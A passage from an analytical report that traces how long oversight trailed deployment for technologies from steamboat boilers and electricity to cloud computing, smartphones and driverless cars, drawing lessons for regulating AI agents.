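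California's legislature acted after an intruder broke into a state data centre in early April 2002. The centre held the names, social security numbers and payroll details of all 265,000 state employees. Its operators discovered the breach on 7 May, during routine maintenance, and the employees learned of it on 21 May. The breached server sat outside the centre's firewall and lacked a patch that would have stopped the attack. State senator Steve Peace reworked an existing bill in response, and the governor signed it on 25 September, less than five months after the discovery.

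California's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) took effect on 1 July 2003. It required companies and state agencies to notify Californians whose unencrypted personal data they reasonably believed an unauthorised person had acquired. Customers injured by a violation could sue. The law applied to anyone doing business in the state, so an online shop in Ohio with one Californian customer had to comply.

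But the law didn't require companies to look for breaches. Skinner points out that a company could avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending notices by choosing not to look, although a court might still hold it responsible under ordinary contract or negligence law.

The card industry's standard did more about detection. Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (15 December 2004) aligned the separate programmes of Visa and MasterCard. One of its twelve requirements is to track all access to card data. A business has to link each access to an individual user, record what happened, when and from where, and protect the log from alteration. Luitel's proposal to attach a task reference to every request would do something similar for agents.

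Publishing the standard didn't get most merchants to follow it. Many missed the compliance deadline of 30 June 2005, and an analyst told SC Media that retailers were still asking whether the card companies were serious. In July, Visa announced that it would stop using CardSystems, a payment processor that had broken the rules, from the end of October. *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) reports that still only 36% of the largest US retailers complied in December 2006. A month later, the retailer TJX disclosed a breach of at least 45.7 million cards, the largest data breach in US history at that point according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 110-70*.

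By then, Visa had announced deadlines backed by fines. insideARM reported that Visa charged merchants' banks $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed the deadline, and $5,000 for each midsize one. Compliance among the largest merchants rose to 65% by autumn 2007 and 77% by the end of the year. The fines probably explain much of the rise, since the requirement had already been in place for more than two years.

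This came close to effective oversight when measured by spending, but not by number of shops. Digital Transactions reported that the 326 largest merchants handled half of Visa's volume. If the 77% of them that complied were of average size, they handled about 39% of it (0.77 × 50%), and the 62% of midsize merchants that complied would have brought the total close to half at the end of 2007, three years after the standard was published. Most shops were still not covered, because as many as seven million small merchants didn't have to demonstrate compliance.

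### How breach-notification laws spread

For almost two years California's law was the only one of its kind. When the data broker ChoicePoint revealed in early 2005 that criminals had obtained consumers' records, it at first notified only Californians, the only people legally entitled to notice. Other states soon passed similar laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Security* (2007) counts 34 states with data security laws by December 2006, and Romanosky and colleagues count 45 with breach-disclosure laws by the end of 2009. Alabama was the last state to pass one, in spring 2018, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alabama Governor Signs Data Breach Notification Law* (2018).

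Most of those 15 years passed before anyone filed a successful bill, so slow legislative procedure doesn't explain the delay. For the 41 states with usable records, Romanosky and colleagues found a median of nine months from the filing of a bill to the law taking effect, and the slowest took two and a half years.

The spread doesn't fit a single logistic curve either. Going from one state to 34 of the 50 in three and a half years implies a steepness of about 1.3 a year. Going from 34 to 45 took another three years, a steepness of only 0.48. Extending the early curve at the end of 2006 would have put the 45th state in early 2008, more than a year too soon. The last five states took over eight more years. Counting states also understates early coverage, because California's law already reached companies across the country. One law firm advised its clients to notify every affected person in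 the United States.

It is less clear how much good the laws did. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 5.7%. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used two decades of complaints to compare different kinds of law. Basic notification rules cut reports of identity theft by about 3–5%, while a duty to notify state regulators cut them by about 10%. Laws that forced companies to disclose even low-risk breaches raised reports by about 5%. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) considers the laws' effectiveness far from settled.

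A law can meet the earlier definition of effective oversight, which requires coverage and enforcement, without reducing harm much. For agents, Kesari's results favour incident reports to a regulator over notices to users alone. Notices rely on people acting on them, and fewer than 10% of the 163,000 consumers affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free credit monitoring.

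Reported breaches rose after states began to require disclosure, but Romanosky and colleagues warn against reading this as a rise in breaches, since earlier ones often went unrecorded. The "first large breach" of a technology is therefore the first one that somebody disclosed. Once reporting of agent incidents becomes compulsory, a similar rise in reports would be a sign of better monitoring at least as much as of worse agents.

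Europe had binding data protection law much earlier, through a 1995 directive, but no general duty to report breaches. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, replaced that directive on 25 May 2018 and requires companies to report many breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. Counting from the start of web shopping in 1995, Europe's lag was zero years for a data protection law and 23 years for a general duty to report breaches.

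### Cloud computing

Cloud providers rent out storage and computing power over the internet. Amazon launched its storage service in March 2006 and began renting out servers that August. Businesses adopted these services slowly. About a quarter of EU companies with ten or more employees bought cloud services in 2018, which puts mass adoption 12 years after release.

In cloud computing, a private body again moved first when the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published security guidance in 2009. The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in December 2011. An independent assessor tests a cloud service against a fixed list of controls, and federal agencies can reuse the result instead of each doing its own review. Providers had reason to comply because agencies were large customers, but FedRAMP had no authority over what a bank or a retailer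 bought.

An international standard for cloud security, ISO/IEC 27017, followed in December 2015. It sets out which controls belong to the provider and which to the customer. Private buyers may ask for it in contracts, but no general law requires it.

The division of responsibility mattered in March 2019, when an attacker copied data on about 106 million people from servers that the bank Capital One rented from Amazon. She used a badly configured firewall to obtain temporary credentials, which the storage system accepted. Capital One learned of the theft in July from an outsider's email. It had the records needed to reconstruct the attack, but keeping them would not meet the definition of monitoring used for agents, because nobody noticed the problem in time to stop it.

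Capital One's contract made it responsible for configuring the cloud services it rented, and in August 2020 a US banking regulator used existing powers to fine the bank $80 million. Liability for software usually works this way. Frank, in CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, finds that licence agreements, private contracts and out-of-court settlements decide many software disputes, while federal law still defines liability poorly. If liability for agents develops the same way, contracts will assign losses long before a statute does, and companies with weaker bargaining positions will bear more of them.

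The first binding cloud law was the EU's network security directive, which covered cloud providers and which member states had to write into national law by May 2018. The Capital One breach, the first large one on this timeline, came after a response, a standard and a law. This order may partly reflect late disclosure of an earlier breach. Hackers stole login details for about 68 million accounts from the storage company Dropbox in 2012, but the public didn't learn the scale until 2016. Using that breach instead would put the law six years after the first large breach rather than one year before it.

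Rules for particular weaknesses in cloud computing took much longer. Access tokens let software, including AI agents, use an account without entering the password again. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens and read US officials' email. The State Department detected the intrusion partly because it had paid for extra logging, which many other customers didn't have.

A January 2025 executive order then directed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on managing cloud tokens and keys, as *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services* explains. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) published the draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, that December. NIST (2026) issued the final version on 15 September 2026, 20 months after the order and 20 years after Amazon's launch.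 The document only makes recommendations to agencies and cloud providers, so it counts as a response to the token problem but not yet as a required standard, a distinction that will matter for agent identity.

### Smartphones

Apple's iPhone, released in June 2007, is a more sensible start for the smartphone timeline than earlier smartphones because it led to the mass market for apps. By mid-2010, about a quarter of US mobile subscribers had a smartphone.

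Private companies controlled smartphone apps almost from the beginning. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 and reviewed every app before customers could install it. Google's store for Android phones was more open at first, and in March 2011 Google had to remove more than 50 malicious apps and remotely delete the copies people had already downloaded. This meets both parts of the definition of monitoring, because Google could notice the malicious apps, though late, and stop them.

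The platform owners could see an app's code and behaviour at review, but not what its developer later did with the data. The social networking app Path uploaded users' entire address books to its servers without asking. An independent programmer discovered this in February 2012 by examining the data the app sent. That September, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before reading a phone's contacts. Android users had to accept an app's full list of permissions at installation until late 2015, when Google let them grant or refuse sensitive ones while using the app.

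Path took users' address books, and nobody had to refund those users. Copying an address book doesn't create a loss that a bank has to cover, as stealing a card number does, so the pressure on developers came from bad publicity and from the platform owners' wish to keep customers. This is probably why controls on data collection arrived one permission at a time, usually after an embarrassing incident.

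Regulators applied existing law to apps early on. In August 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled its first case against an app developer, W3 Innovations, for collecting children's personal information without parental consent. The company paid $50,000 under a 1998 children's privacy act. In early 2012 California's attorney general got six platform companies to agree that apps should have privacy policies, and in 2013 the FTC fined Path $800,000. Revised children's privacy rules that explicitly covered mobile data, such as location, took effect in July 2013.

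The smartphone timeline has no date for a required standard because, 19 years after the iPhone, no such standard binds most apps. App store rules are demanding, but each platform owner writes its own and can change them at will, so they aren't a specification agreed by a recognised body. Smartphones are therefore a censored case for standards, even though they are one of the better examples of private control. Agents could end up in the same position. They rely on three families of models, which gives a few companies the kind of power that Apple and Google have over apps, and those companies could enforce strict rules without a public standard ever appearing. A review before release would catch less with agents, though, because an agent can take a new series of actions each time someone uses it, while an approved app will usually keep running the same code.

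### Connected devices

Connected devices include cameras, thermostats, video recorders and other household equipment that connects to the internet. They have no obvious launch date. The first network camera went on sale in 1996, but few households had anything similar until the 2010s, so the release of the Nest thermostat in 2011 is a reasonable start for the consumer market. Mass adoption came within a couple of years of 2018, depending partly on whether televisions count as connected devices.

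The first enforcement against connected devices came early, as it did with smartphones. In September 2013 the FTC settled with TRENDnet, a maker of home cameras, after hackers posted live video from hundreds of its customers' homes. The FTC relied on its general power to act against deceptive claims, because the company had advertised the cameras as secure.

That case did little to change how other manufacturers built their products. In 2016, malware called Mirai scanned the internet for cameras, recorders and routers, and tried about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords on each. It took over as many as 600,000 devices and used them to flood targets with traffic. In October, one such attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of a day.

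An infected camera usually kept working, so its owner had no reason to suspect anything. The manufacturer had already been paid, and the damage fell on Dyn and its customers, who had no contract with the owner or the manufacturer. Industry groups had published voluntary guidelines before the attack, but no private body both bore some of the losses and had the power to cut off an offender, as Visa did. The state had to apply the pressure, and it took years to do so.

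California passed the first US law on connected-device security in September 2018, requiring reasonable security features from January 2020. For devices accessible from outside a local network, manufacturers can comply by giving each unit its own password or making the user set a new one. The UK published a voluntary code in October 2018, which became the basis for a European standard in 2020. On 29 April 2024, the UK made three of the code's provisions compulsory. Manufacturers selling there can't use universal default passwords, must provide a contact for reporting flaws and must state how long security updates will last. US agencies have faced limits on their own purchases since December 2022, but these follow guidance rather than a testable specification, so the UK date better marks when a standard became mandatory.

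The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further and covers most products with digital elements, including software. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other obligations, including security requirements for products, apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty therefore began ten years after Mirai, and the security requirements will apply eleven years after it if the EU keeps to the timetable.

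Compulsory reporting is an important step because voluntary schemes have a poor record. Frank describes a US government programme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies joined, but an inspector general reported in 2020 that few had shared anything useful. Aviation has done better with a system that sends anonymous reports to an independent organisation instead of to regulators or competitors. Agent developers have the same reasons to keep quiet as other technology companies, so a voluntary incident database might receive few reports even if many of them joined.

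### Lags from each start date

The table shows how many years oversight lagged behind first release, mass adoption and the first large breach. These occurred in 1995, 2001 and 1999 respectively for online payments; 2006, 2018 and 2019 for cloud computing; 2007, 2010 and 2011 for smartphones; and 2011, 2018 and 2016 for connected devices. Each lag is the difference between two calendar years, so it could be off by up to a year. A minus sign means oversight came first.

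| Technology | Milestone | Year | From release | From mass adoption | From first large breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | First response (Visa's programme) | 2000 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| | Required standard (card industry) | 2005 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| | Binding law (California) | 2003 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| | First enforcement (FTC) | 2003 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Cloud computing | First response (industry guidance) | 2009 | 3 | −9 | −10 |
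| | Required standard (FedRAMP) | 2011 | 5 | −7 | −8 |
| | Binding law (EU) | 2018 | 12 | 0 | −1 |
| | First enforcement (Capital One fine) | 2020 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Smartphones | First response (FTC app case) | 2011 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | Required standard | None by 2026 | Over 19 | Over 16 | Over 15 |
| | Binding law (children's privacy rules) | 2013 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| | First enforcement (FTC app case) | 2011 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
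| Connected devices | First response (TRENDnet case) | 2013 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| | Required standard (UK) | 2024 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| | Binding law (California) | 2020 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| | First enforcement (TRENDnet case) | 2013 | 2 | −5 | −3 |

Several entries involve a judgement. The first enforcement for online payments is the FTC's June 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess, whose website had exposed customers' card numbers. Visa's programme counts as an industry-wide response because it bound nearly every shop that took cards online. Apple's review doesn't count because it covered only Apple's phones; including it would bring the first response for smartphones forward to 2008. Counting FedRAMP as a required standard is the most generous judgement, since it bound only suppliers to the federal government. If a standard had to reach most commercial customers, cloud computing would have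 no required standard either.

The choice of start date changes the result most for cloud computing, where release and mass adoption are 12 years apart. FedRAMP came five years after Amazon's launch but seven years before a quarter of businesses had moved to the cloud, so the same programme can look late or early. For smartphones the choice makes only three years' difference. The delay before binding law varies less when measured from mass adoption (zero to three years for all four technologies) than from release (six to twelve years). With only four cases, and adoption dates that are uncertain by a year or two, some of that agreement may be luck. These figures also count only the first law anywhere in the US or EU, which can leave most users uncovered for years, as the first breach notification law did.

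The date of first release is uncertain for connected devices. Counting from the 1996 camera instead of the 2011 thermostat would add 15 years to every lag in that column, making California's 24 years instead of nine. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, has a similar problem. It estimates a lag of about 30 years for computer hacking, but the events it lists give about 20 years, from the discovery of a way to trick telephone networks in the mid-1960s to the US computer crime laws of the mid-1980s. Counting from 1971, when people were selling devices for this purpose, gives about 15 years.

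Agents are estimated to reach mass adoption about two years after first release in software work and almost five years after release in the economy as a whole. These gaps are closer to the one for smartphones than to the one for cloud computing. Even if oversight came as quickly as FedRAMP did, five years after release, it would reach agents in 2029, about three years after mass adoption in software work and shortly after mass adoption across the economy.

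## Collecting timelines from boilers, electricity, cars, aircraft and driverless vehicles

Boilers, electric wires and vehicles can kill people when they fail, whereas people mostly lose money or privacy when online shops and cloud services fail. Records of how governments and companies responded to such accidents go back two centuries. The timelines below use the same milestones as the computing ones, except that the first serious accident replaces the first large breach. Dates are again for the US unless otherwise noted.

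### Steamboats: a weak law, then an effective one

Robert Fulton began the first commercially successful steamboat service in 1807, and by about 1820 steamboats carried most upstream traffic on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers. The first serious accident on those rivers came in 1816, when a boiler on the *Washington* exploded and killed several people.

Nobody knew exactly why boilers exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) recounts how the Institute's team spent five years on experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the Institute printed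 only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers heard of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a print run of 10,000. Much of what the team learned took more than a decade to reach the people running the boilers.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the disaster pushed the House to act. The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* became law on 7 July. It required an inspection of each steamboat's boilers every six months. The owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, and the inspector certified whether, in his opinion, the boilers were "sound and fit for use". The act did not specify a test or a pressure limit. According to Langlois and colleagues, inspections were often perfunctory or fraudulent,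 and even a thorough one was nearly useless without a pressure test.

The liability rules were strict. A court had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The U.S. Congress passed a much more detailed law on 30 August 1852. It placed two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, at each of 25 named ports. Every year they had to test each passenger steamer's boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure, and no steamer could legally carry passengers without passing. The law capped the working pressure of a standard new high-pressure boiler at 110 pounds per square inch. The government now paid for inspections, and inspectors could license engineers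 and pilots.

The table averages the yearly explosion rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.044 |
| 1833–37 | 0.023 |
| 1839–43 | 0.010 |
| 1847–51 | 0.009 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 |

Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from the first law, passed in 1838, even though explosions more than halved afterwards. Their regression separated each law's effect from the existing downward trend, the age of the boats and crowding. They estimated that the 1852 law cut explosions per person-mile by about 65% and deaths by about 83%. (The coefficient for explosions is −1.049 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−1.049 is 0.35.) The effect was no longer significant when they moved its start back to 1850 or 1848. That supports the law as the cause, although better pumps and gauges were spreading at around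 the same time.

The finding about the 1838 law is less certain. The rate fell sharply after the law and then barely changed for a decade, roughly as it would after a one-off improvement, and the paper doesn't print the regression that includes the law. The case for calling the law weak rests as much on its design, because it had no testable requirement and its inspectors relied on the people they inspected for their fees.

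The explosion rate fell by 80% between the late 1820s and the years just before the effective law of 1852, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have done more for safety than regulation did. The law still made a large difference. They project that the earlier trend wouldn't have brought explosions down to the 1853 rate even by 1860.

The 1852 law also left gaps. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,000 people on board, exploded near Memphis, killing over 1,100 of them. Congress put the local inspectors under a central authority in 1871.

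### Insurers as boiler inspectors

The steamboat laws didn't cover factory boilers. In Britain, private inspectors checked them instead. The engineer William Fairbairn set up an association in Manchester in January 1855, and 271 steam users paid for its inspectors to check their boilers. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, quotes Fairbairn's hope that the scheme would remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

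The association lost no money if a boiler it had inspected blew up, which put off some potential members. In 1859 a rival began selling inspection together with insurance, and by 1864 competition had forced the association to offer its own guarantee. The first American boiler insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, followed in 1866.

Boiler insurers had a reason to look for faults because they paid for explosions. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916) reports that insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, and that an insurer that cut this spending risked raising claims by more than it saved. Early premiums also rose with the boiler's pressure, so owners paid more for running a greater risk. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous.

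But insurers could inspect only the boilers they insured. Bartrip reports that private inspectors covered fewer than 20% of British boilers in 1870, and their customers were probably the more careful owners. An insurer that found a dangerous boiler could refuse to renew the policy but couldn't shut the boiler down, and some owners kept using boilers that had failed. In 1880, 14 years after Hartford opened, 170 boilers exploded in the US and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

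Bartrip concludes that private inspection almost certainly delayed government action in Britain. The inspection companies lobbied against a compulsory scheme in 1869, and the chairman of the parliamentary committee that then considered the question also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Parliament's first law on factory boilers, in 1882, provided only for inquiries after explosions. Britain didn't require regular examinations until 1901. Deaths had been falling since about 1870, so the 1882 law can't have started the decline. Stronger steel and better construction probably helped.

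### The boiler code after Brockton

Connecticut passed a boiler inspection law in 1864, but no state had a detailed code for building boilers when a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, on 20 March 1905. The boiler was an old spare that the chief engineer distrusted. The explosion brought down the wooden building, which then caught fire, and 58 people died.

Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, and the board published them in 1908, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915. Other states had begun to write their own codes, which made it expensive for manufacturers to sell across state lines. Western manufacturers worried that a national code would help their eastern competitors. But after California adopted the code, its leading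 manufacturer built more boilers in three years than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

The last state, South Carolina, took another 90 years. It passed its law in 2005, on the twentieth attempt in 30 years, according to the National Board, an association of boiler inspectors. Commercial users had opposed the earlier bills, and a single senator could block one. Supporters also had few local accident figures to show legislators, because without a law nobody had to report accidents. The successful bill left out other pressure vessels, which removed the main objection, and a fatal explosion in March 2005 hastened its passage.

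### Electricity

New York's fire insurers issued wiring rules for electricity in 1881, a year before Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in the city. They already covered many of the buildings that were about to install electric light, and would have to pay if the wiring started a fire. Boiler insurers, by contrast, covered only the owners who chose to buy a special policy.

Street wires killed people without burning insured buildings, and New York brought them under control in two stages. In 1884 the state ordered its largest cities to put their wires underground, but the companies largely ignored the order. In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in the wires above a busy Manhattan street while a crowd watched. The city began cutting down dangerous wires in earnest that winter, after a court lifted an injunction protecting them.

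Insurers also helped write the National Electrical Code of 1897 and charged less to cover buildings that followed approved practice. About a quarter of American homes had electricity by 1917, so the standard came 20 years before mass adoption.

### Cars: early rules for drivers, late rules for makers

Commercial car production began in the US in 1896, and by 1919 there was about one car for every four households. Police and states began to control drivers almost at once. In 1899, a New York policeman arrested a taxi driver for speeding, and a car killed a pedestrian in the city for the first time. Connecticut passed a statewide speed limit in 1901.

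Manufacturers' liability took longer. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Buick had sold the car to a dealer and bought the wheel from another company, so it argued that it owed MacPherson nothing. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer of a product that would be dangerous if badly made owes a duty of care to the people who will use it, even without a contract. Buick could have found the defect by inspecting the wheel. A shopper whose AI agent buys the wrong thing could face a similar argument if the provider built the agent on another company's model.

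The ruling bound only New York. Other states adopted the principle over several decades, and Massachusetts did so only in 1946.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 introduced federal safety rules for manufacturers, 50 years after the Buick case. Most of the first standards applied from January 1968. Cars had become safer long before then, as steamboats had before 1852. Deaths per million vehicle miles fell by two-thirds, from 0.182 in the mid-1920s to 0.060 in 1957, according to Langlois and colleagues. Safety can therefore improve before a law is passed, which is a point in favour of Rinehart's argument for waiting. But people drove so much more that deaths still reached about 50,000 a year by 1966.

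New safety features then spread only as fast as people replaced their cars. Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years* (2012) reports an estimate by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body affiliated with the insurers' road safety institute, that a new feature typically takes about 30 years to become available on 95% of vehicles on the road. Side airbags took 10 years to reach 25% and another five to reach 50%, which corresponds to a steepness of 0.22 a year on the logistic curve. That curve would reach 95% after 28 years, close to HLDI's estimate of 31. Actual use is lower because the earlier figures counted a feature as available even if it was an optional extra, as a later HLDI study explains.

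A mandate or an industry-wide promise can speed up the spread of a safety feature. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* projected that automatic braking, which manufacturers had promised to fit to new cars, would go from about 5% of vehicles in 2018 to 24% in 2023, which implies a logistic steepness of 0.36 per year. A provider that can update its agents centrally doesn't have to wait for old versions to be replaced one by one, as with cars, but a company running a downloaded model on its own computers could keep an unsafe version for years.

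### Aircraft and drones

The lag for aircraft depends heavily on the starting point. Britain passed national rules in 1920, 17 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, and the US did so in 1926, after 23 years. Hardly anyone flew as a passenger for most of that time. Daily flights between London and Paris began in 1919, a year before the British law. America's first scheduled passenger service opened in Florida in 1914, 12 years before the US law, but closed within months. Western Air Express, which stayed in business, began carrying passengers in May 1926, the same month the US law passed.

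Connecticut passed a law on flying in 1911, but pilots who crossed state lines needed a national system. Aviation companies asked for one because they thought people wouldn't fly in large numbers until the government made flying safer. By the end of 1926, federal rules required licences for pilots and airworthiness checks for commercial aircraft. That was about 40 years before a quarter of Americans had ever flown.

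Because of those laws, a regulator already existed when consumer drones went on sale in 2010. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had announced in 2007 that commercial drone flights needed its permission, and it proposed its first drone fine in 2013. Rules for small commercial drones followed in August 2016, limiting height and speed and requiring the operator to pass a test.

Requirements for identifying drones in flight took longer. The FAA issued a rule in January 2021 requiring most drones to broadcast an identity and location, and began full enforcement in March 2024. So for almost eight years, operators had rules to follow but officials often couldn't tell who was breaking them. The same could happen with agents if lawmakers set rules for users before websites can reliably tell whose agent is visiting.

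### Driverless cars

Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars in 2011, nine years before Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix. In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had no permit. In 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver hit and killed a woman in Arizona, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

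In June 2021 the federal road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It used powers that began with the 1966 act, so it didn't need a new law. In 2024 it fined the driverless taxi company Cruise $1.5 million for leaving important details out of those reports.

State licensing allowed an even faster response. On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later.

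California intervened against Waymo before anyone was hurt. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In response, Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of Waymo's two recalls had no fix yet.

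These powers let officials restrict a service after something goes wrong, but no federal standard yet requires driverless cars to pass a test of driving ability. Driverless cars are therefore a censored case for standards, meaning that only a minimum lag is known so far.

### Lags from each start date

The next table gives the start dates, and those for factory boilers are the roughest. Steam supplied about half of US manufacturing power by 1870, so its share probably passed a quarter around 1850, give or take a decade. A boiler explosion in New York killed 67 people in 1850.

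| Technology | First release | Mass adoption | First serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807 | 1820 | 1816 |
| Factory boilers | 1805 | 1850 | 1850 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 1917 | 1889 |
| Cars | 1896 | 1919 | 1899 |
| Passenger aircraft | 1914 | 1966 | 1908 |
| Drones | 2010 | Not reached | 2015 |
| Driverless cars | 2020 | Not reached | 2018 |

The accident date for aircraft is the first death of an aeroplane passenger, and for drones it is a crash in the White House grounds that hurt nobody. The lags below are in years, and a minus sign again means oversight came first. "Before" means oversight has arrived but mass adoption hasn't. Factory boilers and aircraft have no row for first enforcement because the dates are too uncertain.

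| Technology | Milestone | Year | From release | From mass adoption | From first serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | First response (federal study) | 1830 | 23 | 10 | 14 |
| | Required standard (pressure tests) | 1852 | 45 | 32 | 36 |
| | Binding law (first act) | 1838 | 31 | 18 | 22 |
| | First enforcement (government-paid inspectors) | 1853 | 46 | 33 | 37 |
| Factory boilers | First response and binding law (Connecticut) | 1864 | 59 | 14 | 14 |
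| | Required standard (Massachusetts) | 1908 | 103 | 58 | 58 |
| Electricity | First response (insurers' rules) | 1881 | −1 | −36 | −8 |
| | Required standard (national code) | 1897 | 15 | −20 | 8 |
| | Binding law (New York wires) | 1884 | 2 | −33 | −5 |
| | First enforcement (New York wires) | 1889 | 7 | −28 | 0 |
| Cars | First response and enforcement (speeding arrest) | 1899 | 3 | −20 | 0 |
| | Required standard (federal) | 1968 | 72 | 49 | 69 |
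| | Binding law for drivers (Connecticut) | 1901 | 5 | −18 | 2 |
| | Binding law for makers (federal) | 1966 | 70 | 47 | 67 |
| | Liability ruling (*MacPherson*) | 1916 | 20 | −3 | 17 |
| Passenger aircraft | First response and binding law (Connecticut) | 1911 | −3 | −55 | 3 |
| | National law and required standard | 1926 | 12 | −40 | 18 |
| Drones | First response (FAA notice) | 2007 | −3 | Before | −8 |
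| | Required standard (remote identification) | 2024 | 14 | Before | 9 |
| | Binding law (operating rules) | 2016 | 6 | Before | 1 |
| | First enforcement (FAA fine) | 2013 | 3 | Before | −2 |
| Driverless cars | First response and binding law (Nevada) | 2011 | −9 | Before | −7 |
| | Required standard | None by 2026 | Over 6 | Not reached | Over 8 |
| | First enforcement (Uber permits) | 2016 | −4 | Before | −2 |
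| | Crash reporting (federal order) | 2021 | 1 | Before | 3 |

The table dates steamboat enforcement from 1853, the first full year of the new inspections, because inspections under the 1838 law were so poor. It treats the electrical code as required because insurers offered lower premiums only to buildings that met it, though owners could legally ignore the code where no city had adopted it.

The gap between a weak law and an effective one was 14 years for steamboats, five for New York's electric wires and 19 for British factory boilers. A forecast that treats the first law on AI agents as the start of effective oversight could be too early by a similar amount.

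### What shortened the lag

Visible deaths helped to get laws passed, especially when a bill was already waiting. The US Senate had approved the 1838 steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, and South Carolina's boiler bill had passed the state senate before the fatal accident in 2005. The manner of death seems to have mattered more than the number. Langlois and colleagues quote a historian of steamboats who thought legislators responded less to relative risks than to "the shock of individual disasters". Road accidents killed far more people than boilers, but usually only one or two at a time, and federal rules for car makers took 70 years. Most harm from agents so far has been closer to the unwanted shirt than to a deadly explosion, so public pressure may build slowly.

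Insurers shortened the lag between deployment and oversight most when they already covered the people at risk. Fire insurers could set wiring rules before most buildings had electricity, whereas boiler insurers had to find customers one at a time and helped keep the government from regulating boilers. Insurance for AI agents could have either effect, depending on how many users buy it.

Having a licensing body already in place helped enforcement much more than it helped standards. California could suspend Cruise in three weeks because the company needed a permit to operate, but drone identification still took 14 years with an experienced regulator in charge. In the US, a company needs no licence to release an agent that shops or writes code, so regulators have no licence to suspend after an accident. The nearest equivalents to a licensing body are private companies that can already cut an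 agent off, such as card networks and the developers of the underlying models.

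## Judging what machine-speed action changes

How much harm a fast agent can do depends on two delays. The response time runs from a harmful action until someone or something stops it, and may last seconds, hours or days. The oversight lag is the years that institutions take to require a control. In the shirt example, the response time runs from the agent's order to its cancellation, while the oversight lag runs until shops have to check an agent's orders against its user's instructions.

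When agents act at machine speed, a slow response clearly allows more harm. The effect on how far oversight trails deployment is less obvious. Sudden, dramatic losses might push regulators to act sooner, or the technical difficulty of controlling fast systems might delay them.

### Automated trading

The closest precedent is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* dates it to 1998 but describes it as marginal until 2005, when it began to grow dramatically. High-frequency firms did roughly a fifth of US share trading in 2005 and more than half by 2009, so 2006 is a reasonable date for mass adoption. In January 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, asked for comments on the practice and proposed a rule on risk checks.

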